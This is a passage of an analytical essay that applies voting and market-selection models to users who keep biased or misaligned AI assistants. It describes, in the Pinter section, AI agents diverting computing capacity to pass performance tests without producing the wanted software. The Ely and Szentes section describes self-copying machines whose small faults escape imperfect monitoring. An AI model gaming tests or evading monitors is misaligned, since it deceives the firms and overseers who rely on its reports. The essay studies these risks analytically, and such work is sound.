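Ferejohn's remedy is for voters to judge the incumbent by the total she produces for everyone. She then gains nothing by leaving somebody out, because she has to produce the same total however she divides it. Voters regain all the control a single voter would have. Political scientists call this sociotropic voting, and Ferejohn suggests that its advantages might explain why studies find so much of it. He points out that the state of the economy affects how incumbents do in almost every country studied. But voters might reward economic growth simply because it raised their own incomes, which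 weakens this evidence for sociotropic voting.

Voters will also disagree about how to measure total performance, and candidates will try to lure groups away from a shared measure by offering them favours. Ferejohn thinks voters would resist such offers once they had agreed on a rule, but his model doesn't explain how they would agree on one.

Even if they did, judging by the total would not protect each person's share. An incumbent who produced 30 and gave all of it to one voter would do as well under this rule as one who gave 10 to each of three. If we extend the rule to policies that take from people, it would discourage favouritism only when some people lose more than others gain. It would count against a politician who took 3 from some to give 2 to others, but in favour of one who took 2 and gave 3.

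### Working out what kind of politician is in office

In Ferejohn's model, voters can credibly threaten to dismiss an incumbent for a bad term because all politicians are the same. Her replacement will be no better or worse, so voters neither gain nor lose by dismissing her. They can therefore follow whatever rule gives politicians the best incentives.

This stops working once politicians differ in type. Fearon argues that voters might like to commit to a rule that motivates politicians, but on election day it makes sense for them to consider only which candidate is the better type. The incumbent's past actions matter to them only as evidence of what she is like.

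To see how the clue works, suppose that half of all politicians are good and half are bad. A good politician has an 80 per cent chance of producing a good result, and a bad one has a 40 per cent chance. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an incumbent is good after a good result is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2/3.

After a bad result, the same calculation gives a 1/4 chance that the incumbent is good. An untried challenger has an even chance of being good, so voters should keep an incumbent who succeeded and replace one who failed. This rule looks just like Ferejohn's threshold, although voters aren't using it to punish the incumbent.

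An election gives a politician a reason to make an effort only if her reputation is close enough to the challenger's for one result to change the vote. If voters start out 90 per cent sure that the incumbent is good, a bad result lowers this to 75 per cent, which is still above the challenger's 50, so they re-elect her anyway. If they start out only 10 per cent sure, a good result raises this to about 18 per cent, and they still dismiss her. She has no electoral reason to make an effort in either case.

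Discipline can also get in the way of selection. Besley, in *Principled Agents?* (2006), describes a model with two terms of office. Good politicians always do what voters want, whereas bad ones would rather serve themselves but may behave well in the first term in order to get a second. If a share π of politicians are good and a share λ of the bad ones imitate them, the chance that a politician who behaved well is good is

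π / (π + (1 − π)λ).

If half of politicians are good, and voters re-elect those who behave well and replace each of the others with a random newcomer, the results are as follows.

| Bad politicians who imitate good ones | Chance that a re-elected politician is good | Good conduct, first term | Good conduct, second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Half | 67% | 75% | 62.5% |
| All | 50% | 100% | 50% |

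When all the bad politicians imitate the good ones, every politician serves voters well in the first term, so voters cannot tell which ones are bad. They then re-elect the bad politicians, who serve themselves in the second term. In this example, voters are still better off with more imitation, because they gain more in the first term than they lose in the second. But even an unbroken record of good conduct is poor evidence of character when everyone has a strong reason to behave well.

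Over a longer period, selection may make up for weak discipline. In *Replacement and Reputation*, Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) model voters who watch an incumbent's performance and decide whether to replace them. Some politicians always make an effort, while others are opportunists who may shirk. Good long-run outcomes are always possible. When conditions make opportunists easy to motivate, voters may get lasting effort from them, but some shirking may also continue forever. When conditions make opportunists hard to motivate, they never behave fully well, and voters depend on selection instead. This is encouraging for voters, but it assumes that some politicians always make an effort and that performance means the same thing to everyone.

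### Able politicians and loyal voters

A politician may be very good at governing and still govern mainly for some people. *Competence and Ideology* (Bernhardt, Câmara and Squintani, 2011) models elections in which politicians differ in ability, which every voter values, and in ideology, on which voters disagree. Voters know the incumbent's ability and have seen her policies, but they know nothing about the challenger except her party.

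Suppose a voter in the middle expects a benefit of zero from a typical challenger. Her benefit from the incumbent is the incumbent's ability minus the distance between the incumbent's policy and the one she wants. An incumbent with an ability of 2 can then go 2 steps from the middle without losing her vote, and one with an ability of 5 can go 5. If both would ideally go 6 steps, the more able incumbent has to give up only 1 step to stay in office, while the other has to give up 4, so the more able one is more likely to think the compromise worthwhile.

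Bernhardt and colleagues find that abler incumbents are more likely to compromise and win re-election, even though their compromises are further from the middle. Long-serving politicians therefore tend to be both more able and more extreme than newcomers. Voters in the middle are choosing sensibly and know what they are getting, but people on the far side of the ideological divide bear more of the burden and might well prefer a less able politician. Users who compare a misaligned but useful assistant with an unknown replacement could likewise keep using it.

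Bernhardt and colleagues also find that all voters benefit when politicians are generally more able. One reason is that an able incumbent has less freedom to be partial when her challenger is likely to be able too.

Group loyalty can protect even a politician who lacks ability. In *Parochial Politics* (2007), Banerjee and Pande consider voters who prefer their own ethnic group's party. Suppose this preference is worth 3 points of candidate quality and one group has a majority. The majority's party can win with a candidate who scores 4 against a rival who scores 6. The minority's party can win only if its candidate is more than 3 points better. As loyalty grows, the majority party's winners get worse on average and the minority party's winners get better.

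Banerjee and Pande tested this in the north Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, where voting along caste lines became much stronger between 1980 and 1996. They asked local journalists and politicians how corrupt candidates from both periods were. As they had predicted, corruption worsened most among winners from the party of the locally dominant group. The respondents were recalling candidates' reputations, in some cases more than twenty years later, so their answers may partly reflect what people thought of the parties by the time of the survey. But a general decline in opinions of politicians would not by itself explain why the difference depended on which group was dominant.

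### Popular decisions and minorities

Voters may also reward the wrong decision because they don't know which one is right. A politician panders when she knows better but does what is popular. *Leadership and Pandering* (Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts, 2001) explains when she will do this. In its model, an executive has private information about which of two policies will work, and this information is more reliable if she is competent. Voters think one of the policies is probably better. If she chooses the other, they may think she is incompetent and has bad information.

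The incumbent doesn't need to worry if voters will see the results before they vote, because success will prove her right. Her choice also doesn't affect her prospects if she is far ahead of the challenger or far behind. The temptation is strongest when the race is close and the results will come after the vote. Voters' threat to dismiss her also has the most force under those conditions.

Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, ask who should make a decision when pandering is likely. They compare a referendum, a politician who can be re-elected, and a "judge", their term for an official who doesn't answer to voters. An official in this model wants both to stay in office and to leave a legacy, meaning the satisfaction of having done what she thinks best.

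Suppose that the popular policy is right 60 per cent of the time and that 70 per cent of officials share the public's aims. Officials know which policy is right, and those who don't share the public's aims prefer the wrong one. A referendum gets the decision right 60 per cent of the time. A judge simply does what she thinks best, so she is right 70 per cent of the time. What a politician does depends on how much she wants to stay. Let G be the value to her of making the decision she prefers, R the other rewards of a term in office and δ the weight she gives to the next term. If she prefers the unpopular policy, she will still choose the popular one when

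δ(G + R) > G.

When holding office is valuable enough for this to be true, every politician chooses the popular policy, which is right only 60 per cent of the time. Voters also learn nothing about which politicians are good, because good and bad ones act alike. As in Barro's model, a more valuable office makes politicians easier to control, but here voters' control leads politicians to choose the popular policy even when it is wrong.

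If a politician cares less about staying in office, she does what she thinks best, and the election helps voters keep officials who share their aims. An official who picks the popular policy then has about a 78 per cent chance of sharing the public's aims, compared with 61 per cent for one who picks the unpopular policy. Voters will therefore re-elect officials who pick the popular policy and replace those who don't. They will sometimes dismiss a good politician who was right to pick the unpopular policy, but on average their second-term officials will be better than a judge they can't remove.

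Maskin and Tirole conclude that judges are most useful when the public knows little about a decision, finds it hard to learn more and will not see the results for a long time. They also favour leaving decisions to judges where the majority's wishes would do great harm to a minority. Suppose a measure gives 1 to each of 60 people and takes 3 from each of the other 40. It does twice as much harm as good, yet a majority wants it, and a politician who needs their votes has reason to adopt it. The voters control her and understand what she is doing, so better information about her would not protect the other 40.

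An unaccountable judge may also be partial. Maskin and Tirole note that the achievements an official is proud of might be favours for an interest group, which could reward her later. Voters couldn't remove an unaccountable official for this, so Maskin and Tirole recommend giving such officials less discretion than elected ones.

### What Spanish and Brazilian voters did

In these models, voters keep a politician who serves herself or her friends either because they don't know what she is doing or because they know and think she is worth it. Studies of corruption offer a way to tell these reasons apart, since a corrupt politician may also be good for the town.

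Fernández-Vázquez, Barberá and Rivero, in *Rooting Out Corruption or Rooting for Corruption?* (2016), studied Spain's 2011 local elections, in which many mayors faced allegations of corruption after a long housing boom. Some of the alleged deals brought money into the town. For example, a mayor who took a bribe to let a developer build on protected land might also create construction jobs and make local landowners richer. Other mayors had allegedly taken public money without bringing residents any benefit. Voters punished mayors accused of corruption that brought no local benefits, but not those accused of corruption that did.

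This is what we would expect if people judge by their own gain. However, the study was not a randomized experiment. Towns where developers wanted to build may have differed from others in ways that also helped their mayors, and residents may have been slower to believe an allegation against someone who had brought them work. The researchers also had to use their own judgement to decide which deals benefited a town. Still, ignorance of the allegations is unlikely to explain the result by itself, because they were public in both kinds of town.

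Winters and Weitz-Shapiro reached a different conclusion about Brazil in *Lacking Information or Condoning Corruption* (2013). In an experiment within a national survey, interviewers described an imaginary mayor and asked people how likely they would be to vote for him. The description varied at random in whether he took bribes and whether he had completed many public works or few. Taking bribes greatly reduced his support, and completing many public works did little to make up for it. Respondents therefore didn't seem willing to knowingly accept corruption in exchange for results, and Winters and Weitz-Shapiro infer that corrupt politicians survive mainly because voters lack information about them.

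Random assignment makes this a cleaner comparison than the Spanish one, but respondents lose nothing by rejecting an imaginary mayor, and few people like to tell an interviewer that they would vote for a corrupt one. The interviewers also stated the bribery as a fact, whereas real voters usually hear an accusation from a newspaper or a rival party, along with a denial. Brazil's later evidence from official audits and real votes is therefore a useful check.

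The two results may also be compatible, because the studies involved different trade-offs. The Brazilian mayor took bribes and also built things, and respondents could reasonably hope for another mayor who would build as much without taking bribes. In the Spanish towns, the corrupt deal itself brought the jobs, so an honest mayor might have brought fewer. If this explains the difference, voters are least likely to remove a politician when their own benefits come from the wrongdoing. The people harmed by building on protected land may live in other towns and have had no vote in the election.

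## The view that users keep a harmful assistant because it is useful

Voters may keep a capable but biased politician because the challenger might be worse, and users may keep a biased assistant for the same reason. How much harm they will tolerate depends on how good the alternatives are.

### Two groups of customers

An example with invented numbers shows how the argument about elections applies to products. Suppose that assistants book appointments with doctors, garages and hairdressers, and that some of them save the best times for customers of a particular bank. The bank's customers are group A and everyone else is group B. Half of all assistants are competent and worth 10 to a user, and the other half are worth 4. A quarter of the assistants in each half favour group A, which adds 2 to their value for each A user and subtracts d for each B user. A user who leaves an assistant gets one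 replacement at random and keeps it.

| Assistant | Share of assistants | Worth to an A user | Worth to a B user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, neutral | 3/8 | 10 | 10 |
| Competent, favouring | 1/8 | 12 | 10 − d |
| Incompetent, neutral | 3/8 | 4 | 4 |
| Incompetent, favouring | 1/8 | 6 | 4 − d |
| Random replacement, on average | | 7.5 | 7 − d/4 |

A users keep every competent assistant and drop every incompetent one, because a replacement is worth 7.5 to them. A B user with a competent favouring assistant stays as long as

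10 − d ≥ 7 − d/4,

which is true for any d up to 4.

| Loss d | Competent favouring assistant, to B | Random replacement, to B | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 6.25 | Stays |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | Has no reason to leave |
| 5 | 5 | 5.75 | Leaves |
| 6 | 4 | 5.5 | Leaves |

When d is 3, both groups drop every incompetent assistant and keep every competent one. Half of the replacements are competent, so the share of users with a competent assistant rises from a half to three-quarters. The share with a favouring assistant stays at one in four, because the assistants people keep are just as likely to be favouring as the ones they drop. If the groups are the same size, favouring assistants do more harm than good, since they take 3 from each B user for every 2 they give an A user, and users' choices remove none of this harm.

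When d is 5, B users leave competent favouring assistants, but A users stay with them. The share of B users with a favouring assistant falls to about 16 per cent, while the share of A users with one remains 25 per cent.

When d is 6, a B user gets 4 from a competent favouring assistant, the same as she would get from an incompetent neutral one. She should leave in either case, but she can't tell which kind she has. Incompetent neutral assistants are three times as common as competent favouring ones, so the chance that hers is a favouring one is one in four. That was also the chance before she used it, so her bad experience gives her no reason to accuse the provider of favouritism.

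More generally, if competent assistants are worth g more than incompetent ones and a share p of assistants favour group A, B users stay with a competent favouring assistant up to

d = g / (2(1 − p)).

Users tolerate larger losses when assistants differ widely in competence or when disloyalty is common. B users would tolerate a loss of 6 if half of all assistants favoured A, but no more than about 1.3 if competent assistants were worth only 2 more than incompetent ones. This resembles the finding that politicians who favour one group have less freedom when their challengers are likely to be competent too.

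### Looking for something better

B users stay because a replacement might be incompetent. If they could choose one that they knew was competent, it would be worth 10 − d/4 to them on average. Whenever d is above zero, this is more than the 10 − d they get by staying, so they would leave over even the smallest loss.

But A users could use the same information. A competent neutral assistant is worth 10 to them, and a random competent replacement is worth 10.5 because it may favour them. If switching is free, they will leave competent neutral assistants. After everyone has had one chance to switch, about 34 per cent of A users and 16 per cent of B users have a favouring assistant. Better information about competence has helped users find assistants that suit them, but if the groups are equal in size, the overall share of favouring assistants is still one in four.

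Trying several assistants would also help B users. Suppose they can keep drawing replacements, and each attempt takes time and trouble worth c. If d is at most 6, a B user with a competent favouring assistant can do better only by drawing a competent neutral one. She has a 3/8 chance of drawing one and would gain d from it, so she stays only if 3d/8 is at most c. If c is 1, she tolerates a loss of up to about 2.7 instead of 4, and if c is 0.3, she tolerates only 0.8.

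*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace through which apps buy access to language models, and found that many apps use several models at once. New models gained users quickly, then levelled off within weeks. App developers can probably compare models more carefully than most people who chat with an assistant, so ordinary users may search less.

### When leaving doesn't help

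So far, B users have lost d only if they used a favouring assistant themselves. Now suppose that group A's assistants take the best appointments from everyone in group B, including people who book through a loyal competitor. For a B user with a competent assistant, staying is worth 10 − d and leaving is worth 7 − d, so she stays however large the loss is. If d is 9, staying is worth 1 and leaving is worth −2.

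A users could end the loss by leaving, but they would have to care about it. Suppose that each A user's favouring assistant costs one B person d, and that an A user counts this loss at a fraction s of its size. She leaves a competent favouring assistant when

12 − sd < 7.5 − sd/4,

which means when sd is more than 6. For a loss of 12, she would have to care about a stranger's loss more than half as much as her own.

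*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models how users might come to reject a harmful assistant. A village has two genies. One claims to have granted every wish and lets the harms fall on the neighbours. The other considers the harm first, and may change or refuse the wish. Villagers eventually notice when a wish wasn't really granted, and they tell each other. Under certain assumptions about how readily villagers respond to each other's experience, the careful genie will very probably take over once its adoption passes a critical level, but below that level the village drifts back to the first genie. The community must also be small enough for the takeover to happen before its shared resources run out.

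Villagers in this model have a selfish reason to switch, because the first genie cheats its own users as well as harming their neighbours. A booking assistant that gets its A users better appointments gives them no such reason. The careful genie's success can also turn out badly, because once everyone uses it, the village cannot go back, even if the genie measures harm in a way the villagers would reject.

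### The case for relying on a misaligned system

A person can rationally keep an assistant she knows is partly disloyal. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), Herrmann, Qian and colleagues point out that people already hand decisions to financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay. In their account, whether a person should let an AI agent decide for her depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its aims match hers, and which decisions and options are open to it.

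Handing over every possible decision to an agent is much harder to justify than handing over a particular kind. Even when the principal and the agent have the same aims, the principal must trust the agent's beliefs totally, meaning that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, she must come to expect at least t herself. If their aims may differ, a further theorem shows roughly that, once she learned what the agent believes and wants, she would have to agree with its preferences between any two actions. Otherwise there will be some decision she would rather make herself.

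A particular kind of decision requires much less. In one of their examples, Alice may open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal chance. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the two wrong values before deciding, but he decides as if every payoff were either 4 higher or 3 lower than it is for Alice, with equal chance. Averaged over the twelve equally likely cases, Alice gets about 1.92 if she lets Bob decide. Without the bias, he would get her 2.33. His information raises her average by 0.33 and his bias lowers it by 0.42, so she should decide for herself. Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a score that also penalises missed gains.

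A smaller bias would reverse the decision. If Bob misjudged every payoff by less than 1 in either direction, he would open the same boxes as an unbiased Bob, and Alice would get the full 2.33. Misalignment harms Alice only when it changes what the agent does. For example, a booking assistant that secretly prefers one garage does not harm a driver if that garage would do the best repair anyway.

An agent's greater reach can also outweigh its misalignment. In another example, Alice has access to three boxes, and Bob has access to those three and two better ones. They have the same beliefs and aims, and each opens a box only if its average payoff isn't negative. If every available box is equally likely to come up, Alice gets about 0.67 on average and Bob gets 1.9. Bob could keep up to 1.2 for himself and Alice would still do better by hiring him. But greater reach can also give an agent access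 to much worse options, and then even good aims may not justify relying on that agent.

The B users who stay at a loss of 3 are making a limited choice of this kind, about a single task. The argument for keeping the assistant weakens as they delegate more decisions to it, because its other loyalties will change what it does in some of them. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people could learn by trial and error when to delegate, but think this becomes less useful as the stakes rise. Finding out that an assistant chooses poor surgeons can do a person far more harm than finding out that it chooses poor hairdressers.

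An assistant's misalignment may even help its user. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) considers an assistant that shortlists items for a user who sometimes chooses the wrong one. If the assistant wrongly ranks a bad item above a slightly better one, the user is more likely to see the bad item next to a good one, which makes the good one easier to recognise. This works when the assistant has mixed up two of the items the user values least, but she does worse if it undervalues her favourite. A provider with something to sell is unlikely to limit its bias to the items that matter least to the user.

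*Friend or Foe* (2025) takes a more suspicious view of an AI whose aims are unknown. Its AI aims either to help or to harm, and reports how a patient's characteristics relate to whether a treatment works. A harmful AI has to avoid contradicting facts the user already knows, which limits the lies it can tell. The more a user knows independently, the less she risks by keeping an assistant whose aims she doubts, but people often want an assistant for the tasks they know least about.

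Like the guarantees for competing assistants, these calculations count only the user's own gains and losses.

### Votes and purchases

Buchanan (1954), in *Vote et marché*, compared individual choice in voting with individual choice in the market, treating both as ideal types. For assistants, the main difference is that an election imposes one result on everyone, whereas each customer can leave independently.

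Suppose 60 A people and 40 B people all use the same competent favouring assistant, and each A person gains 2 from it while each B person loses 5. If they voted on whether to replace it for everyone, the A majority would keep it, even though B people would lose 200 in total and A people would gain only 120. In a market, the B people can leave without needing a majority. They are also less exposed than Ferejohn's divided voters, whom an incumbent could play off against one another.

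If the numbers were reversed, a vote would remove the assistant, but in a market the 40 A people could keep it. This may not matter if their better appointments were taken only from the assistant's other customers. Once the B people leave, the assistant has nobody to take appointments from, and the A people get 10 instead of 12. They still prefer this to a random replacement worth 7.5, so the assistant stays on the market and may favour them again when new B customers sign up. If it can take appointments from people who use other assistants, the favouritism continues even after the B people leave.

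Many assistants can stay in business at the same time. Fradkin finds that some new models mainly attract new customers while others take them from competitors, which suggests that the models differ in quality and in whom they suit. The American think tank Brookings tested seven chatbots, including two overtly political ones, in *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*. It found that new chatbots on conservative social media sites performed unevenly. An overtly political chatbot can survive with a small group of loyal customers, even though a party with the same level of support might never win office.

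Providers can also change their prices. At a loss of 5, a discount of 0.75 is enough to keep a B user. An A user would pay up to 4.5 extra before leaving, so a provider that can charge the two groups differently could easily afford the discount. The discount leaves the B user as well off as she would expect to be with a random replacement, but still 4.25 worse off than with a competent neutral assistant. Keeping her this way costs the provider far less than compensating her for the harm would.

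Prices may restrain misaligned systems more indirectly. In the model in Pinter's *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), firms let AI agents decide how to use computing capacity. The agents value both their firm's profit and an unauthorised task, such as passing performance tests without producing the software the firm wanted. If they divert a lot of capacity to that task, the AI produces less of the useful work that employees build on, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less.

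However, diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm. For example, a 20 per cent chance of losing half of all income cuts expected profits by 10 per cent but leaves the agents' test scores unaffected, so cheating on tests becomes relatively more attractive. Investors in AI capacity take this common risk as given, because no single investor noticeably affects it. The economy can therefore end up with either a little diversion or a lot. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values and found only the low-diversion outcome at their central estimates, but these estimates are guesses. A person who loses appointments to other people's assistants faces a similar problem, because the price of her own assistant does not reflect her loss.

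### Providers can retrain their assistants

A provider can retrain an assistant when customers complain, whereas voters can't turn a bad politician into a good one. The threat of losing customers may therefore lead the provider to remove the favouritism and keep the assistant on the market.

In the booking example, a provider whose favouritism causes B users a loss of 5 could keep them by reducing the loss to 4. It has no reason to reduce it further unless they find a better alternative. It could also keep them by leaving the loss at 5 and raising the assistant's competence by 0.75. Its choice depends on which option is cheaper and on how much it earns from the bank. Users who leave over a bad result don't tell the provider whether they wanted more loyalty or more skill.

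Retraining also makes past experience a less reliable guide, because an update may change an assistant's behaviour but not its name or price. A user who had a good experience last year may know little about the assistant she is using now. Providers can make an assistant better or worse more quickly than voters can replace a politician.

### Sorting by politics

If the users who stay with an assistant are the A users it favours, and its provider retrains it on their reactions, it may come to favour them more. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* examines how this could happen with political opinions.

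The study begins with an earlier experiment in which 1,884 Americans judged the output of four AI systems and then chose which to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties' choices was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in a later one that paid people for accurate answers. People evidently kept choosing along party lines when accuracy earned them money, although they may have believed that the system they found agreeable was also more accurate.

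Participants returned to a model they had previously preferred 71 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if they had chosen at random among four. The study's estimates imply a rate of about 65 per cent with neutral labels and 77 per cent with brand names. Brand loyalty may explain some of the difference, but people may also have returned because they still liked the answers, and repeat choice alone can't distinguish habit from satisfaction.

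The researchers then trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback drawn from the OpinionQA surveys. One learned from an audience that was 90 per cent Democratic, the other from one that was 90 per cent Republican. They tested both on 160 new questions on which the parties disagree strongly. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the paired models chose different answers on 41 per cent of the questions, compared with 21 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B and 12 per cent for Mistral-7B. In all five runs with each kind of model, the average difference was in the expected political direction.

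For Qwen, the effect extended to subjects left out of the training. It was weaker and less consistent for the other two models. Lighter training produced differences on only 3 to 4 per cent of questions for Qwen and Mistral, so how hard a company trains on feedback matters a great deal. The researchers also didn't train pairs on the same audience, so some of the disagreement could be random, though chance is a poor explanation for its consistent political direction. A 90 per cent partisan audience is also far more lopsided than the choices in the earlier experiment would produce.

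In the study's simulation of 5,000 users and four models, each user tends to choose a model whose political position z, between −1 and 1, is close to their own. If the model's current users have an average position of f, its next position is

new z = z + η(f − z) − λz.

Here η is how strongly the model responds to feedback, and λ is how strongly its provider pulls it back towards a neutral position. In the main simulation, η is 0.05 and λ is 0.01. With a fixed audience, a model whose users average 0.3 would settle at 0.25, or at 0.15 if λ were raised to 0.05. In the simulation, however, the audience changes, because a model that moves to the right attracts more users from the right. Small initial differences between models grew into lasting ones, and the models almost always kept their original order from left to right.

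The result depends on how sensitive people are to a model's politics. The earlier experiment doesn't establish this, because users could have been reacting strongly to small differences or weakly to large ones. The main simulation uses a value near the top of the plausible range. If users are less sensitive or the pull towards neutrality is stronger, the initial differences may not grow. The researchers also never tested whether real people would notice the differences between their trained models and choose among them on that basis.

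Politically slanted assistants do not necessarily serve some people at others' expense, because a slanted answer need not impose a loss on anyone. But the same process could preserve favouritism. Users who benefit from it stay and approve of it, while those who lose by it leave, so the provider's feedback comes mostly from satisfied users.

Personalised assistants could serve both groups without driving either away. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested six AI systems with scripted users who differed only in their stated politics, and found that some systems changed their answers to suit the user. Such tailoring might reduce the sorting of users between assistants, but it would also make unequal treatment harder to notice, because each user sees only the answers meant for them.

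Providers can also pool feedback from different groups before training. In a small test with one model and one run per condition, full pooling reduced disagreement between the paired models from 32 per cent of questions to 4 per cent. A company can pool feedback from its own customers, but customers who left may now use a competitor's assistant. Neither company has much reason to share its users' feedback with the other.

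## The view that selection spreads misaligned systems

Pessimists such as Hendrycks think that competition can make harmful assistants more common, rather than just leave them in place, because whatever wins resources multiplies. Their reasoning resembles an older argument in economics about which firms survive.

### What survival rewards

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, asked how economists could predict what firms do when managers rarely know enough to maximise profit. He imagined thousands of drivers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Someone who knows which road has them can predict where the cars will be later, although no driver planned anything. In the same way, firms may find a profitable practice by luck or copy it from a successful rival, and firms that lose money disappear. Alchian stressed that a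 firm needs only some profit to survive, not the maximum.

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, drew the stronger conclusion that firms behave as if they maximised profit, because a firm that strayed far from doing so would not stay in business for long. He compared firms to the leaves on a tree, which grow as if each had worked out how to get the most sunlight.

Neither argument implies that the surviving practices are good for anyone except the firm. In Alchian's example, the drivers who keep going are those on the road with petrol, wherever it leads. A booking assistant that takes appointments from people who use other assistants may earn its provider as much as one that finds the same appointments honestly, in which case selection by profit will not favour the honest one.

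Later economists asked whether markets at least favour people who see the world accurately. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that they do if traders are equally patient and markets are complete, meaning that people can trade a claim on every possible future event. Under these conditions, traders who predict accurately end up with nearly all the wealth, whatever their attitude to risk.

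Suppose that it rains on 60 per cent of days and that Ann and Bob bet on the weather every day. Ann knows the true chance of rain, while Bob thinks it is 50 per cent, and each divides their savings between rain and dry weather according to what they believe. Ann's wealth relative to Bob's rises by a fifth on wet days and falls by a fifth on dry ones. On average, its logarithm grows each day by

0.6 ln(1.2) + 0.4 ln(0.8) ≈ 0.020.

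If Ann and Bob start with equal wealth, Ann will typically have about seven and a half times as much as Bob after 100 days. But if she spends 5 per cent of her wealth every day and he spends only 2 per cent, his lower spending gives him a growth advantage of about 0.031 a day, and he eventually holds nearly all the wealth despite being wrong about the weather.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, found that traders' survival in complete markets depends only on their patience and beliefs. In incomplete markets, a trader with mistaken beliefs may outlast an equally patient one with accurate beliefs, for example because his mistakes lead him to save more.

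Markets for assistants also leave some harms uncompensated, because people who lose appointments to a stranger's booking assistant can't charge its provider for the loss.

### Machines that help make their successors

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which AI helps produce more AI. Each firm owns one machine, and software divides the machine's output between new machines and goods for people. Every new machine receives a copy of the same software. An efficient machine makes exactly one replacement and uses the rest of its capacity to produce goods.

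Suppose that an error appears in the code of a few machines, so that each makes 1.1 copies of itself instead of 1. People get slightly fewer goods, and the faulty machines pass the error on to their copies. If firms treat all machines alike, an error that began in one machine in a thousand will be present in about one in ten after 50 generations. This doesn't require anyone to design the machines to spread, or the machines to want anything.

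In Ely and Szentes's model, humans keep a good deal of control. Firms buy machines to make a profit and decide how much electricity each one gets, so they can leave a machine unplugged. Whether this control is enough to stop misaligned machines from spreading depends on what buyers can see.

If buyers can read the software perfectly, each kind of machine can have its own price. When machines that copy themselves too often are worth nothing, a firm that owns one can't profit from the extra copies, so it gives the machine too little electricity to spread, and the efficient economy is stable. But if every kind of machine sold for the same price, firms would be equally happy to make machines or goods, and the faulty machines would spread even though buyers could read the software.

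If buyers can't tell machines apart at all, every machine gets the same price and the same electricity. Any machine that makes extra copies then outgrows the efficient ones. The only stable outcome is an economy in which machines produce only machines and people have nothing to consume. A machine that went back to making goods would produce fewer than one copy of itself, so its kind would die out.

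The most realistic case lies in between. Buyers see how many machines a firm produced, but with some error. Even if they scrap all of a firm's new machines whenever the reading is too high to have come from an efficient machine, a small enough fault will still spread. To see why, suppose that readings can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction and that larger errors are steadily rarer. (These numbers are invented.)

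| Extra copies per machine | Chance that buyers notice | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 2% | 2% | just under 1 |
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.92 |

A machine that makes 5 per cent more copies dies out because buyers catch it too often. A machine that makes 1 per cent more copies spreads, because halving a small fault halves the machine's advantage but cuts the chance of detection to a quarter. Ely and Szentes prove that some fault is always small enough to escape, however precise the readings are. The efficient economy is therefore never stable, and the only stable economy is the one without consumption.

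The proof covers where the economy can settle, but not how long that takes. In the example, a 1 per cent fault takes about 470 generations to become ten times as common. If readings were ten times as precise, the fastest-spreading fault would take about 46,000 generations. Better monitoring could therefore greatly delay the eventual outcome, even if it can't prevent it.

The result also requires that errors in buyers' readings tail off smoothly. If every reading within 0.1 of the truth were equally likely, buyers would catch a 1 per cent fault 5 per cent of the time, and scrapping those machines would be enough to stop the fault from spreading.

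### Why deliberate choice may not help

One objection is that people, unlike nature, choose deliberately. Developers decide which models to release, and customers decide which to buy. They could refuse systems that spread at people's expense, just as a breeder can refuse to breed from an aggressive dog.

But the buyers in Ely and Szentes's model do choose deliberately. They compare prices, look at the readings and try to make as much money as they can. They fail because they can't see small faults, unlike the user in Collina and colleagues' competition theorems, who can work out how much each assistant would benefit her.

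Developers have a better answer, because they can change the software. The humans in the model can only stop buying a machine or cut off its power, while a real company can keep an original copy of its software, compare later versions with it and retrain them. It could also return to the original at regular intervals, even without finding a fault, though it would lose any improvements made since. These options make an endless build-up of copying errors less likely than the theorem suggests. They help less if systems write and test much of their successors' software, because the comparison may then depend on the systems the company is trying to check.

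People may also deliberately select for something harmful. Breeders, for example, selected for flat faces in dogs and produced dogs that struggle to breathe. If a bias towards a sponsor's products makes money, a developer who notices the bias may keep it.

### Agents that police each other

In *Interactive Alignment*, the economist Sylvain Chassang considers a case where people don't choose among AI agents. They write the first rules for a population of agents and have no control afterwards. He asks whether the agents can keep each other serving people by refusing to deal with any that stop.

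His agents run farms, half growing barley and half hops. To make beer, a farm must trade with one that grows the other crop. Each farm then divides its beer between humans and its own expansion. The more beer it puts into expansion, the better its chance of taking over farms that become vacant, and each farm it takes over inherits its rules. Generosity to humans therefore slows a farm's growth. It also doesn't help the other farms, which makes it harder to sustain than generosity within a human group.

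A rule that only requires farms to share fails because a farm that keeps its beer expands faster. Farms can respond by refusing to trade with those that don't share. But a farm that shares and trades with anyone does at least as well as one that checks its partners, so checking may die out, which would let selfish farms find partners again. A rule against trading with farms that don't check has the same weakness, since a farm loses nothing by dropping it.

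The solution is a self-referential rule, under which a farm refuses to trade with anyone who lacks a similar rule. Chassang proves that a few selfish farms cannot invade a very large population that follows this rule. A smaller population is less safe, because repeated changes may eventually produce many selfish farms at once. If rule-followers give away half their beer and trade only with each other, they grow more slowly than selfish farms once selfish farms make up more than a third of the population. By then they have few trading partners left but still give away as much beer.

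When changes in type are rare and equally likely in both directions, the long-run share of the population that follows the rule is

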